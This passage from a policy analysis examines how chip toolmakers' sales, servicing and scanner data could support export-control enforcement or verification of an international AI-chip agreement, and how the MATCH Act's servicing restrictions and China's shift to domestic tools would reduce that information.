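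Toolmakers' order books might also have revealed new buyers early. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects Lam moved its business to substitutes for the listed companies. The United States did not list SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn until December 2024, and an official reading Lam's order book could have spotted the shift months earlier. The committee wants toolmakers to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, of the machines they export.

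Washington has the least direct access to the most useful files, because foreign toolmakers hold them. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of goods and services to Chinese companies already under American restrictions, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million, so the two foreign firms made about five-sixths of the five firms' combined sales.

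None of this shows what a fab does with its machines. From 2021 to 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to export to SMIC or its restricted affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Another applied for 66 and received 39. The committee's data did not specify the items, and the second toolmaker usually put many SMIC affiliates on one application, so the data can't be used to work out which fab received which machine. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i scanner nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for fabs making older chips, but the sales records cannot confirm that.

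The committee recommends fab inspections and location trackers to fill this gap. Toolmakers would sell only to the final user and track suitable machines continuously, but would report a machine's location to BIS only when they suspected a violation. They would therefore have to judge when to suspect one of their best customers.

### The offer ASML denies making

ASML may once have volunteered for a similar role, but this is disputed. The claim comes from *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The Most Important Machine in the World"), a Dutch book by Baazil and Koc (2025), two journalists who covered the company for Bloomberg. Morales summarises it for Tom's Hardware in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to restrict sales of advanced DUV scanners to China. Until the ban took full effect a year later, ASML was supposed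 to ship only a limited number that it already owed its customers. The book alleges that ASML sold more, that Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, told its chief executive he was entering dangerous territory, and that Washington wanted the company to regain its trust. ASML then allegedly offered to pass on information about its Chinese customers and be "Washington's eyes and ears in China".

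Such an offer would have made most sense as an alternative to a ban on servicing, because ASML could report on Chinese fabs only while its engineers still worked in them.

Baazil and Koc interviewed more than 100 people, nearly all anonymously, and say that every important revelation rests on several sources. ASML did not cooperate. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to an offer to act for a government "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It also denies that ASML knowingly broke any agreement with the Dutch or American governments, and says the company told Baazil and Koc in writing before publication that their account was highly inaccurate. Neither side seems to have published a document that would settle the matter.

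ASML denied offering to act on a government's behalf, but that denial does not cover sharing information with governments. It gave its sales data to the House committee, and in 2026 it circulated in Washington its account of every EUV scanner. The distinction matters legally, but a Chinese fab manager may not care much about it if the same officials get the same facts.

### What the verification literature proposes

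Researchers have written a good deal about verifying international agreements on AI. Most of them want some control over fabs, but they generally don't propose using toolmakers' telemetry.

The closest proposal to using toolmakers' information for verification is in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagines a treaty under which states declare every cutting-edge AI chip, and every machine that makes such chips, to an international organisation, with a location, technical specifications and a unique identifier for each. A state might declare all its machines honestly but understate what they produce. To guard against this, Baker lists instruments built into the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the site.

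A state might instead hide some of the machines. Inspectors would then search declared fabs for unlisted machines, compare the buildings with their declared plans to find secret rooms, and monitor sales by the firms that supply fabs. They would also watch old machines being scrapped.

Baker's instruments would belong to the treaty organisation, and toolmakers would not have to send it anything. He wanted to show that methods that have worked in nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, and he stresses that the sketch is not a policy suggestion. His cost estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting it, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they cannot.

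The other proposals rely more on people and paperwork. Besides counting lithography machines, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors examine sample chips partway through production, though they accept that a state could hide manufacturing capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest registering the main chip plants, inspecting and continuously monitoring them, and tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners. They expect a government to be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want verification to make violations at least a hundred times more costly. That standard would be hard to meet with an instrument left in a Chinese fab between inspections.

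Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready each measure is. They see no technical obstacle to verifying that a fab has shut down, since satellites and electricity monitoring can show it. They think inspecting a working fab, for instance to check that it stays under a production limit, still needs significant effort. Machine data would be most useful for that harder task, because satellites cannot show whether a fab is making 7 nm or 28 nm chips.

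*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that would monitor AI chips from fabrication onwards and halt production at plants where monitoring is not feasible. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written. Members could sell chipmaking equipment to each other only with the consensus of an executive council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China. The accompanying notes suggest starting with memory, processor dies and packaging, along with key inputs such as EUV scanners. Tracking EUV scanners would reveal nothing about China's own production, because no Chinese fab has one, so the annex would also have to include immersion DUV scanners.

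*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes controls further up the supply chain, with Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers in its most tightly controlled tier. It would use barcodes or radio tags to track parts, backed by audits and inspections. A tag could show which fab received a laser, but not how many pulses the laser fired there.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the proposals include tracking chip production and three include inspecting fabs, but no category covers data from toolmakers. Because the categories are broad and a single proposal can contain a hundred measures, one of the proposals could still mention such data in passing, but it is clearly not a main part of any of them. The paper covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems,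 which are most of the difficulty with toolmakers' data.

### A design both governments might accept

A scheme could use the toolmakers' information without depending on their networks. China would first declare the serial number and site of every immersion scanner. Inspectors would compare this list with the sales and service files of ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon, and ask about any machine missing from either the list or the companies' files. The scheme would need little data after that.

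| Data | Purpose | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and site of each scanner | Finding missing or moved machines | Both governments |
| Total wafer passes in the fab, monthly | Limiting how many advanced wafers it could have made | Both governments |
| Wafers entering and leaving the fab, monthly | Separating advanced wafers from ordinary ones | Both governments |
| Passes and laser pulses for each scanner, daily | Checking the monthly totals | Inspectors, on site only |
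| Recipes, mask names, defect maps | Not collected | Nobody outside the fab |

The count at the door is what makes the pass count useful in a fab with mixed products. Suppose a fab's scanners make 17.5 million passes in a year while 1.15 million wafers go through the plant. At 40 immersion passes for an advanced wafer and 10 for an ordinary one, the earlier formula gives 200,000 advanced wafers:

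(17.5 million − 10 × 1.15 million) ÷ (40 − 10) = 200,000

If the fab secretly made 300,000 wafers with the same total number of passes, it could have made only 550,000 ordinary wafers. The number of wafers counted at the door would then fall to 850,000 and reveal the secret production.

A fab could try to restore the count by carrying blank wafers in and out. Hiding the extra 100,000 advanced wafers would take 300,000 blanks, which at roughly $100 each would cost about $30 million. That is cheap for that much advanced production, so inspectors would have to open some outgoing boxes at random and check what kind of chips, if any, the wafers carry.

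The scanners would need a meter that the fab cannot alter without detection. A light sensor could count laser pulses where the beam enters the scanner, and a second sensor could count passes at the wafer loader. Both would feed a sealed, tamper-evident case. The meter would sign each day's count with a secret digital key, so that anyone checking the record could detect a change. Nobody seems to have built such a meter for a scanner. ASML would probably have to help fit the sensors without disturbing the machine. Because the meter would not read ASML's software, it could in principle go on Chinese-made scanners too.

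Each meter's key is a weak point. Scher and Thiergart discuss AI chips that report their own location, and warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake the report. A fab with a copy of a meter's key could likewise report whatever it wanted. Each government would also suspect the other of building a hidden function into the meters. It would help to make extra meters and let each side choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

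To keep the daily figures private, the fab could lodge them each night in encrypted form, before it knew which ones anybody would check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a similar arrangement called a mailbox declaration. Inspectors would later pick a few machine-days (one scanner on one day) at random, have the fab unlock those records, and compare them with the meter. A variant of a formula in Baker gives the number they need:

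n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − f)

Here p is the chance of catching at least one false record, and f is the share of records that are false. If the fab falsified 5 per cent of its records, inspectors would have to open 59 records for a 95 per cent chance of catching a false one. A fab with 30 scanners produces almost 11,000 such records a year, so the inspectors would see about 0.5 per cent of the detailed data.

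This would be a small task compared with nuclear inspection. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and relies on more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors in China would have only about 350 immersion scanners to cover. Visiting 50 fabs every month would mean 600 visits a year, about a fifth of the 2,900 that the IAEA makes, by Baker's figures.

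Exchanging telemetry has a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Each side gave the other the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, and the receiving side could also pick up much of the broadcast itself. A scanner sends its data through a cable that the fab owns, so a foreign government has no second way to receive the data. The sealed meter is meant to make up for that.

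A joint organisation with American and Chinese staff would be better suited than ASML to hold the monthly totals. The daily records could stay in sealed storage at the fab, and toolmakers would keep only their usual service files. Because of China's data laws, Beijing would have to authorise the transfers in the agreement itself. It would probably also insist that Washington not use the data to enforce export controls.

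American officials would find this hard to accept, because the meters might show that a scanner sold for 28 nm chips was printing 7 nm chips, and BIS would have to ignore it. An amnesty for machines that China declares at the start might be the only way to get an honest list.

China would also want something in return, and a guaranteed supply of parts and servicing is the obvious offer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a procurement channel, which Baker calls a novel monitoring mechanism, that required Iran to seek UN Security Council approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. With a similar channel for scanner parts, both governments would know how many laser chambers reached each fab. If fabs trusted the supply, they would also have less reason to hoard, so their orders would follow use more closely.

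### Collecting the data without consent

Washington could try to get the same information sooner by having toolmakers pass it on quietly. This would need no treaty and might work for years, but every use of the information would risk exposing its source. If BIS restricted a fab shortly after ASML's engineers had noticed a relocated scanner there, the fab could guess how Washington knew. It could then cut the remote connection and confine the engineers to one room. Washington should therefore save covert data for a few important decisions.

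The location trackers that the House committee recommends would be public knowledge, but China would not have agreed to them. They would be fairly easy to install in new machines. The hundreds of scanners already in China would need a retrofit, which fabs have good reason to refuse, especially after Beijing's complaint to Nvidia.

Makers of precision machine tools have tried something similar. Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines can shape parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges, so exporters worry about buyers moving them to weapons plants. Some makers, including the Japanese-German group DMG Mori, build in a sensor that detects when somebody moves the machine, which then will not run until the maker unlocks it. The owner therefore has to explain where it has gone. The lock needs no network connection, and unplugging a cable does not defeat it.

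It is hard to judge how well these locks have worked, because people who divert machines are unlikely to report being locked out or breaking the lock. A skilled owner can presumably bypass the lock by replacing the machine's controller. False alarms are also possible, for instance after a strong earthquake.

A lock might help with an older DUV scanner, which another firm could move and reinstall without ASML. But a Chinese fab would see it as a shut-off switch under foreign control. For verification, a motion sensor in the sealed meter would be enough, since it would record any move without stopping the machine. Inspectors would then ask for an explanation, and production could continue in the meantime.

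### Secrets, incentives and reciprocity

Chinese fabs would object that even a pass count alone reveals trade secrets. SMIC already discloses some of this information by publishing its overall utilisation rate every quarter. A count for one fab would reveal more, especially if the fab worked mainly for Huawei, because the count would then roughly show Huawei's output. No privacy technique can remove this problem, since the agreement exists to measure advanced output. The two governments could reduce it by publishing only national totals and letting inspectors check individual fabs. That would be enough if the agreement capped China's total production, but not if it limited each fab.

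Toolmakers also have secrets, but a meter that counts pulses and wafers should expose few of them, since Cymer already bills some customers by the pulse.

The toolmakers' commercial interests are a bigger concern. A toolmaker that reports a violation may lose the customer, and the House committee's figures show how much that could cost ASML. ASML also has a reason to exaggerate how much servicing reveals, because that is an argument against banning it. Putting the meters under a joint organisation would remove the toolmakers from the routine measurements, but inspectors would still depend on them for the original list of machines. Inspectors could compare ASML's list with customs records and Tokyo Electron's list of tracks, so a false entry would go undetected only if it was consistent with both.

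The hardest objection to answer is the lack of reciprocity. Foreign engineers work in Chinese fabs, while Chinese toolmakers have very little access to American fabs. The House committee recommends barring any fab in the world that uses American or allied machines from also using Chinese ones, partly because servicing would bring Chinese staff into sensitive plants. A Chinese official could make nearly the same argument against letting ASML service machines in Chinese fabs.

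The fair reply would be to put the same meters in the fabs that supply American companies and let Chinese inspectors read them. This would be a large concession, because most of the chips measured would belong to American customers. The committee cites an expectation that American companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, more than 15 times its highest estimate of Huawei's output. The meters would also have to cover EUV scanners, which would need a different conversion from passes to wafers.

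TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, which neither Beijing nor Washington recognises as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent for handling this problem. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Chip inspections could use a similar arrangement, although Taiwan would probably resist any version that let officials from Beijing into TSMC's fabs.

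## What a ban on servicing does to the information

Any monitoring scheme that uses toolmakers' records depends on engineers visiting the machines to keep those records current. Export controls can end those visits years before Chinese-made scanners replace ASML's. The controls have already ended most of American toolmakers' access to China's advanced fabs.

### The American withdrawal of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for American support to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, meaning processors at roughly 16 nm or finer, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash with at least 128 layers of cells. The rule applied to people as well as goods, so an American citizen working for a foreign toolmaker needed a licence to repair that company's machines in such a fab. ASML therefore pulled its American staff away from Chinese customers, while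 its Dutch and Chinese engineers carried on.

Lam Research and KLA had engineers stationed at YMTC, the flash-memory maker. Within days of the US export controls of October 2022, both companies reportedly withdrew them and suspended support for machines already installed. The US government put YMTC on the Entity List that December, and the company reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff soon afterwards. But it kept making chips, and TechInsights found one with 232 layers on sale in late 2022 and one with about 270 in early 2025. YMTC probably made the first before the engineers left, but it must have developed the second largely without them.

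YMTC's recovery is weak evidence about what would happen to scanners. A flash plant relies mainly on etchers and deposition machines, which fabs already largely service themselves, and Tokyo Electron and Chinese suppliers could still help. SMIC expanded its 7 nm output after the Americans left, but ASML's engineers had stayed.

American toolmakers can still count what they sell to China's unrestricted fabs. But if Lam's engineers last read the counters on an etcher at YMTC in October 2022, Lam's data on that machine is now more than four years old.

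### Licences in The Hague

Washington then pressed its allies to follow. The agreement it reached with the Dutch in January 2023 covered sales of the more advanced DUV scanners but not servicing. In October 2023 the United States restricted shipments of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Alan Estevez, then head of American export controls, said in April 2024 that his department was discussing with allies which servicing they should stop.

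The Dutch responded with licensing rather than a ban. Tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, citing Reuters, reported that they took over export control of the two older models from the United States in September 2024. Members of the Dutch parliament had asked what the American restriction meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had struggled to get licences from two governments. The Dutch trade ministry confirmed that month that the new licence requirement also covered spare parts and software updates. This let Dutch officials see some of the support these scanners receive, although a global licence would hide much of the detail.

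As of 2026, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in China that those companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The MATCH Act is meant to end that difference between American and allied rules.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would first have American officials ask allied governments to adopt Washington's controls. If the allies did not do so by a deadline, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies directly. It could use the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over foreign goods that depend on American technology. ASML would almost certainly be covered, since its light sources come from California and the bill applies to any machine with any controlled American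 content.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) defines servicing broadly. It covers work "whether in-person or remote", including installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting, process adjustments and updates to software or firmware. A toolmaker without a licence would have to stop remote support as well as visits. The definition does not mention receiving data, so a fab might legally keep sending its logs to ASML. But fabs send logs to get faults diagnosed, and ASML could no longer do that without a licence.

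Training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance" also count as servicing, so once the rule took effect, ASML could no longer teach a fab's own crew before leaving.

The committee's text has three groups of "key" facilities: any plant in China that makes advanced chips, except existing plants that foreign companies still own and run; the SMIC, CXMT and YMTC plants already under American restrictions; and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. Servicing scanners and other "chokepoint" machines would require a licence at any Chinese-owned plant, even one making ordinary chips. Under the exemption for foreign-run plants, ASML's engineers could keep visiting Samsung's and TSMC's Chinese fabs, but they would learn nothing there about Huawei's processors.

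The earliest draft, dated 27 March, was harsher. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) also named Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong in that draft, and it covered any facility that one of the listed companies had ever owned. The table shows how the terms on servicing have changed.

| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing at listed fabs |
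|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence needed, policy of denial |
| Committee text, April 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed, no denial policy stated |
| Amendment to the defence bill, June 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed, no denial policy stated |
| Reported compromise, December 2026 | About eight months | American permission needed, no outright ban |

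Even the April text does not make clear whether licences would be easy to get. One clause requires officials to certify each year that exports to the key facilities face a presumption of denial. The next requires them to certify that applications for servicing "are reviewed under the same standard". This phrase might mean that servicing faces the same presumption of denial, or only that American and allied licensing offices must treat servicing alike.

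Parts would face tighter rules than labour. The April text prohibits exports of covered items to the key facilities if allies do not act, so ASML might get a licence to repair a scanner but be unable to ship the laser chamber it needed. According to ChinaTalk, it is open to interpretation whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers. If they could not, the monthly bills for laser pulses and the parts orders would stop, while some visits would continue.

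### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). The Senate's version also covers servicing. In June the House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

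Negotiators from the two chambers then took it up for the final defence package. House and Senate leaders approved it, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed. *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report in the Business Times, says the negotiators softened the servicing provisions so that foreign toolmakers would need American permission. The House committee had already dropped the explicit policy of denial in April, so the compromise may be close to the committee's text.

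As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package and its final text did not appear to be public. Lawmakers were still arguing over other parts, including military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signed this one on 31 December and it kept the 240 days, the allies' deadline would fall on 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

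The Netherlands has not accepted the compromise. It formally rejected the bill by mid-November, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, later confirmed that the position had not changed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December. If the bill becomes law, the government plans to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Sjoerdsma pointed out that the United States still let some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies.

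### Would the machines stop?

The case for a ban is that China's advanced fabs could not run for long without the engineers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron station there. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would be inoperable within a year. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older scanners at about 40 per cent, against a usual 80. A small loss of precision could therefore be very costly.

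Supporters also argue that a ban would be fairer, because American toolmakers had to leave while their foreign competitors stayed. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of a company's income. That seems far too high for ASML, which earns about a quarter of its revenue from servicing worldwide but only about 4 per cent from servicing in China, based on the earlier estimate of €1.4 billion.

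The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, claimed more than the evidence on servicing supports when he said, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). That may be close to true of new immersion scanners, at least for now, but China already owns hundreds of immersion scanners.

Opponents reply that the people who fix the machines would stay in China, where fabs could hire them directly at a higher salary. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, but notes that a Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers and that unauthorised suppliers of copied parts are common. It says nobody really knows what would happen after a cut-off.

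Some of China's scanners matter more than others, though both sides tend to treat them all alike. By the earlier arithmetic, SMIC's forecast advanced output would keep only about 17 of China's roughly 340 scanners busy. Suppose that in practice it needs 60, and that a ban leaves half the country's scanners unfit for fine layers. The remaining 170 would still be nearly three times the number SMIC needs, although memory makers would want some of them and moving a scanner without ASML is difficult. Chinese fabs would probably protect their AI chips and let older products suffer first. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, so carmakers and electronics firms elsewhere would be affected too.

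A ban would also increase demand for Chinese-made machines. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Lost sales would leave foreign toolmakers with less to spend on the research that keeps them ahead. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, though most of that is from machines rather than servicing.

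### The information in the debate

The information a ban would destroy has played a small part in the official argument. The April text requires annual reports on the controlled equipment, key facilities, diplomacy and licensing policy, but none of them has to cover what toolmakers would stop learning. On the same day, the committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on the impact of chip export controls. That report could reasonably cover the lost information.

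The bill also depends on the kind of information it would cut off. Officials would have to identify every year which Chinese plants make advanced chips, and give industry a confidential way to contribute. In the first year, ASML's engineers could be among the best-informed contributors. After a few years of a strict ban, they would have no recent visits to the plants to draw on.

The bill's supporters face a similar tension. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, co-sponsored the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. His committee had recommended that toolmakers routinely inspect the fabs they sell to. The two positions are compatible for fabs that may still buy machines, but toolmakers would have no customer relationship with the listed fabs to support an inspection.

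Christophe Fouquet has said that servicing shows ASML how its machines are running, which suggests that a ban would deprive the company of that information. @lithos_graphein told Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and mine their data. If he is right, a Chinese competitor would gain the records of faults and performance that ASML now uses to improve its designs.

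### China's penalties for obeying foreign rules

China can also punish companies that leave. In 2020 its commerce ministry set up an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. The ministry can bar listed companies from trading or investing in China, and their staff from entering the country.

The ministry's January 2021 rules address almost exactly the situation that the MATCH Act would create, in which one country's law stops Chinese companies from dealing with companies in a third country. The ministry can order people and companies in China not to comply with such a law. If a company complies without an exemption, the ministry can fine it and the Chinese customer can sue for its losses. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against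 them. The newer regulations that The Economist reported add to these powers.

ASML would therefore be caught between two governments. It would probably obey Washington, because it cannot build scanners without its Californian light sources, and accept whatever penalties Beijing imposed. Beijing has had reason to hold back while Chinese fabs need ASML's help, but a strict ban would remove much of that reason. According to Global Times, the ministry warned in April that China would take unspecified "necessary measures" if the bill became law.

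Beijing can also use these powers directly against sources of information. In October 2025 the ministry put TechInsights, which had been publishing what it found inside Huawei's chips, on the unreliable entity list and barred Chinese organisations and individuals from giving it information. Beijing would have a stronger case for doing the same to a toolmaker that handed fab data to Washington.

### When denial is worth the lost information

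How much output a ban denies depends on how hard it hits and how quickly the fabs recover. If output drops at once and then recovers steadily, a rough formula is:

wafers denied = yearly output × share lost at first × years to recover ÷ 2

SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC implies about 720,000 advanced wafers a year. If a ban halved that output and SMIC recovered steadily over three years, China would lose 540,000 wafers, or nine months of output. If the ban cut output by only a tenth and local engineers steadily restored it within a year, the loss would be 36,000 wafers, or about 18 days of output. The information might never come back, even after the bill expired in five years, because fab operators who had learned to manage alone would have little reason to reconnect and might still distrust ASML.

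The success of a ban would also be hard to measure, because the service engineers best able to report whether scanners were breaking down more often would have left. SMIC publishes a single utilisation rate for all its fabs, and taking apart finished chips does not show how many wafers were scrapped. Officials who saw fewer Ascend processors on the market might credit the ban when the real cause was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

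As far as the public record shows, toolmakers have given American officials sales data and an inventory of EUV scanners, but no counts of wafer passes in China. A government that doubts it will ever get those counts, and expects no agreement with Beijing for many years, loses little by ending servicing visits. A ban makes sense for such a government if it believes that local engineers could not keep the scanners precise, and if the government also cuts off the supply of parts from Cymer, Gigaphoton and the second-hand market.

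Keeping the engineers in place becomes the better choice if an agreement to limit chip output is plausible within a few years, because inspectors would need ASML's records and Washington could offer servicing in return. Washington could impose a ban first and offer to lift it later, but the offer would lose value as Chinese crews learned the work. Keeping the engineers is also better if fabs would recover from a ban within a year or so, since Washington would then lose the information and deny the fabs only a few weeks of output.

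Licensing could avoid part of this trade-off. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, so it could require licensees to report the serial number, address and wafer count of every scanner their engineers service. About 340 scanners need specialised work every six months, so this would produce roughly 700 readings a year, far more than Washington appears to get now. The bill does not require such a condition, and the department would get almost no readings if it refused nearly every application.

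Chinese fabs would know where the readings went. A fab making 28 nm chips might accept that to keep its machines running, while SMIC would be more likely to use local engineers on its 7 nm lines. Refusals would then point to the fabs with something to hide. Beijing could remove that clue by forbidding every fab to accept servicing on those terms.

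## What Chinese-made tools hide, and in what order

A ban on servicing would cut foreign toolmakers off from machines they built. Domestic replacement, the switch to Chinese-made machines and parts, removes more information because foreign toolmakers never have service files, parts orders or remote links for the new machines. How much information outsiders lose depends on which machines the fab replaces. A Chinese cleaning machine hides almost nothing about a fab's output, but a few dozen Chinese scanners could in principle hide most of China's advanced production.

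### How much of a fab is Chinese-made

Most reports put the Chinese share of equipment at 35 per cent in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024. The figure comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association and beat an official target of 30 per cent, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* treats it as a share of fabs' purchases, while Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, and 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, call it a share of installed machines. 이 adds that Chinese toolmakers received only about 23 per cent of what fabs spent on new equipment. Both of 이's figures come from the Chinese research firm Ijiwei.

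The 35 per cent probably counts the machines that China's fabs added during 2025, not all the machines they own. To raise the share of all machines from 25 to 35 per cent in a year, the fabs would have had to add about 67 machines for every 100 they already owned, even if half of the new ones were Chinese. If the figure does count only new machines, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one, partly because nearly all the scanners, the most expensive machines, are foreign.

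Other estimates by value are close to Ijiwei's. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2 per cent for 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2021, and projects 39 per cent by 2030. *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, Bernstein, 2026) estimates 21 per cent, up from 16 per cent in 2024. For monitoring, the number of machines is a better measure than their value, because a cheap etcher hides as many wafer passes as an expensive one.

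The shares differ far more between types of machine. The table combines TrendForce's 2025 figures with Ijiwei's, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools*. The last column gives Chinese companies' share of the world market, from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

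| Type of machine | Share in China, TrendForce | Share in China, Ijiwei | Share of world market, CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist stripping | – | over 80% | – |
| Polishing | – | – | 12.6% |
| Etching | over 40% | 50–60%, older processes only | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Deposition | over 40% | 20–30% | 9.8% |
| Measurement | 25% | – | – |
| Lithography | 18% | below 5% | 0.2% |

The 18 per cent for lithography looks too high. China accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025, so if it bought a similar share of all lithography machines, 0.2 per cent of the world market would be less than 1 per cent of China's. The 18 per cent probably counts many cheap machines, since Tom's Hardware says most of them are for older chips and for packaging, the stage after the wafer leaves the fab. Lin and Rasgon say Chinese shares are lowest in lithography and tracks.

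Chinese officials apply an unwritten quota to new chipmaking capacity. Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that a company seeking approval to build or expand a fab must show, through its purchasing tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese, according to an extract on SoylentNews. One of them said the eventual aim was 100 per cent. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they are more flexible about advanced lines, for which Chinese toolmakers cannot yet supply enough suitable machines, according to TechRider's *China impune utilizarea a 50% echipamente locale în noile fabrici*. If officials count machines rather than money, a fab could meet the quota and still spend most of its budget on ASML scanners.

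Some fabs already use many Chinese-made tools. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, supplies more than 60 per cent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, according to TrendForce, and Reuters' sources said SMIC was testing Naura's etchers on a 7 nm line. More than half the equipment in YMTC's third fab in Wuhan is reportedly Chinese-made. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, SMIC and CXMT both lost significant yield by using Chinese equipment but continued the trials.

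### The Chinese scanners

China began producing its own immersion DUV scanners in 2026. The tech news site The Information reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to build about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. A source then told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest scanner maker. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT should receive the first machines.

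The scanner reportedly prints the layers of a 28 nm process in one exposure each, and could reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, with multi-patterning. This is optically plausible, since all 193 nm immersion scanners face the same physical limit. But multi-patterning also needs very accurate overlay, and nobody has published the machine's overlay accuracy or how many wafers it prints per hour. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s. SMIC was testing that prototype for 7 nm production in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025).

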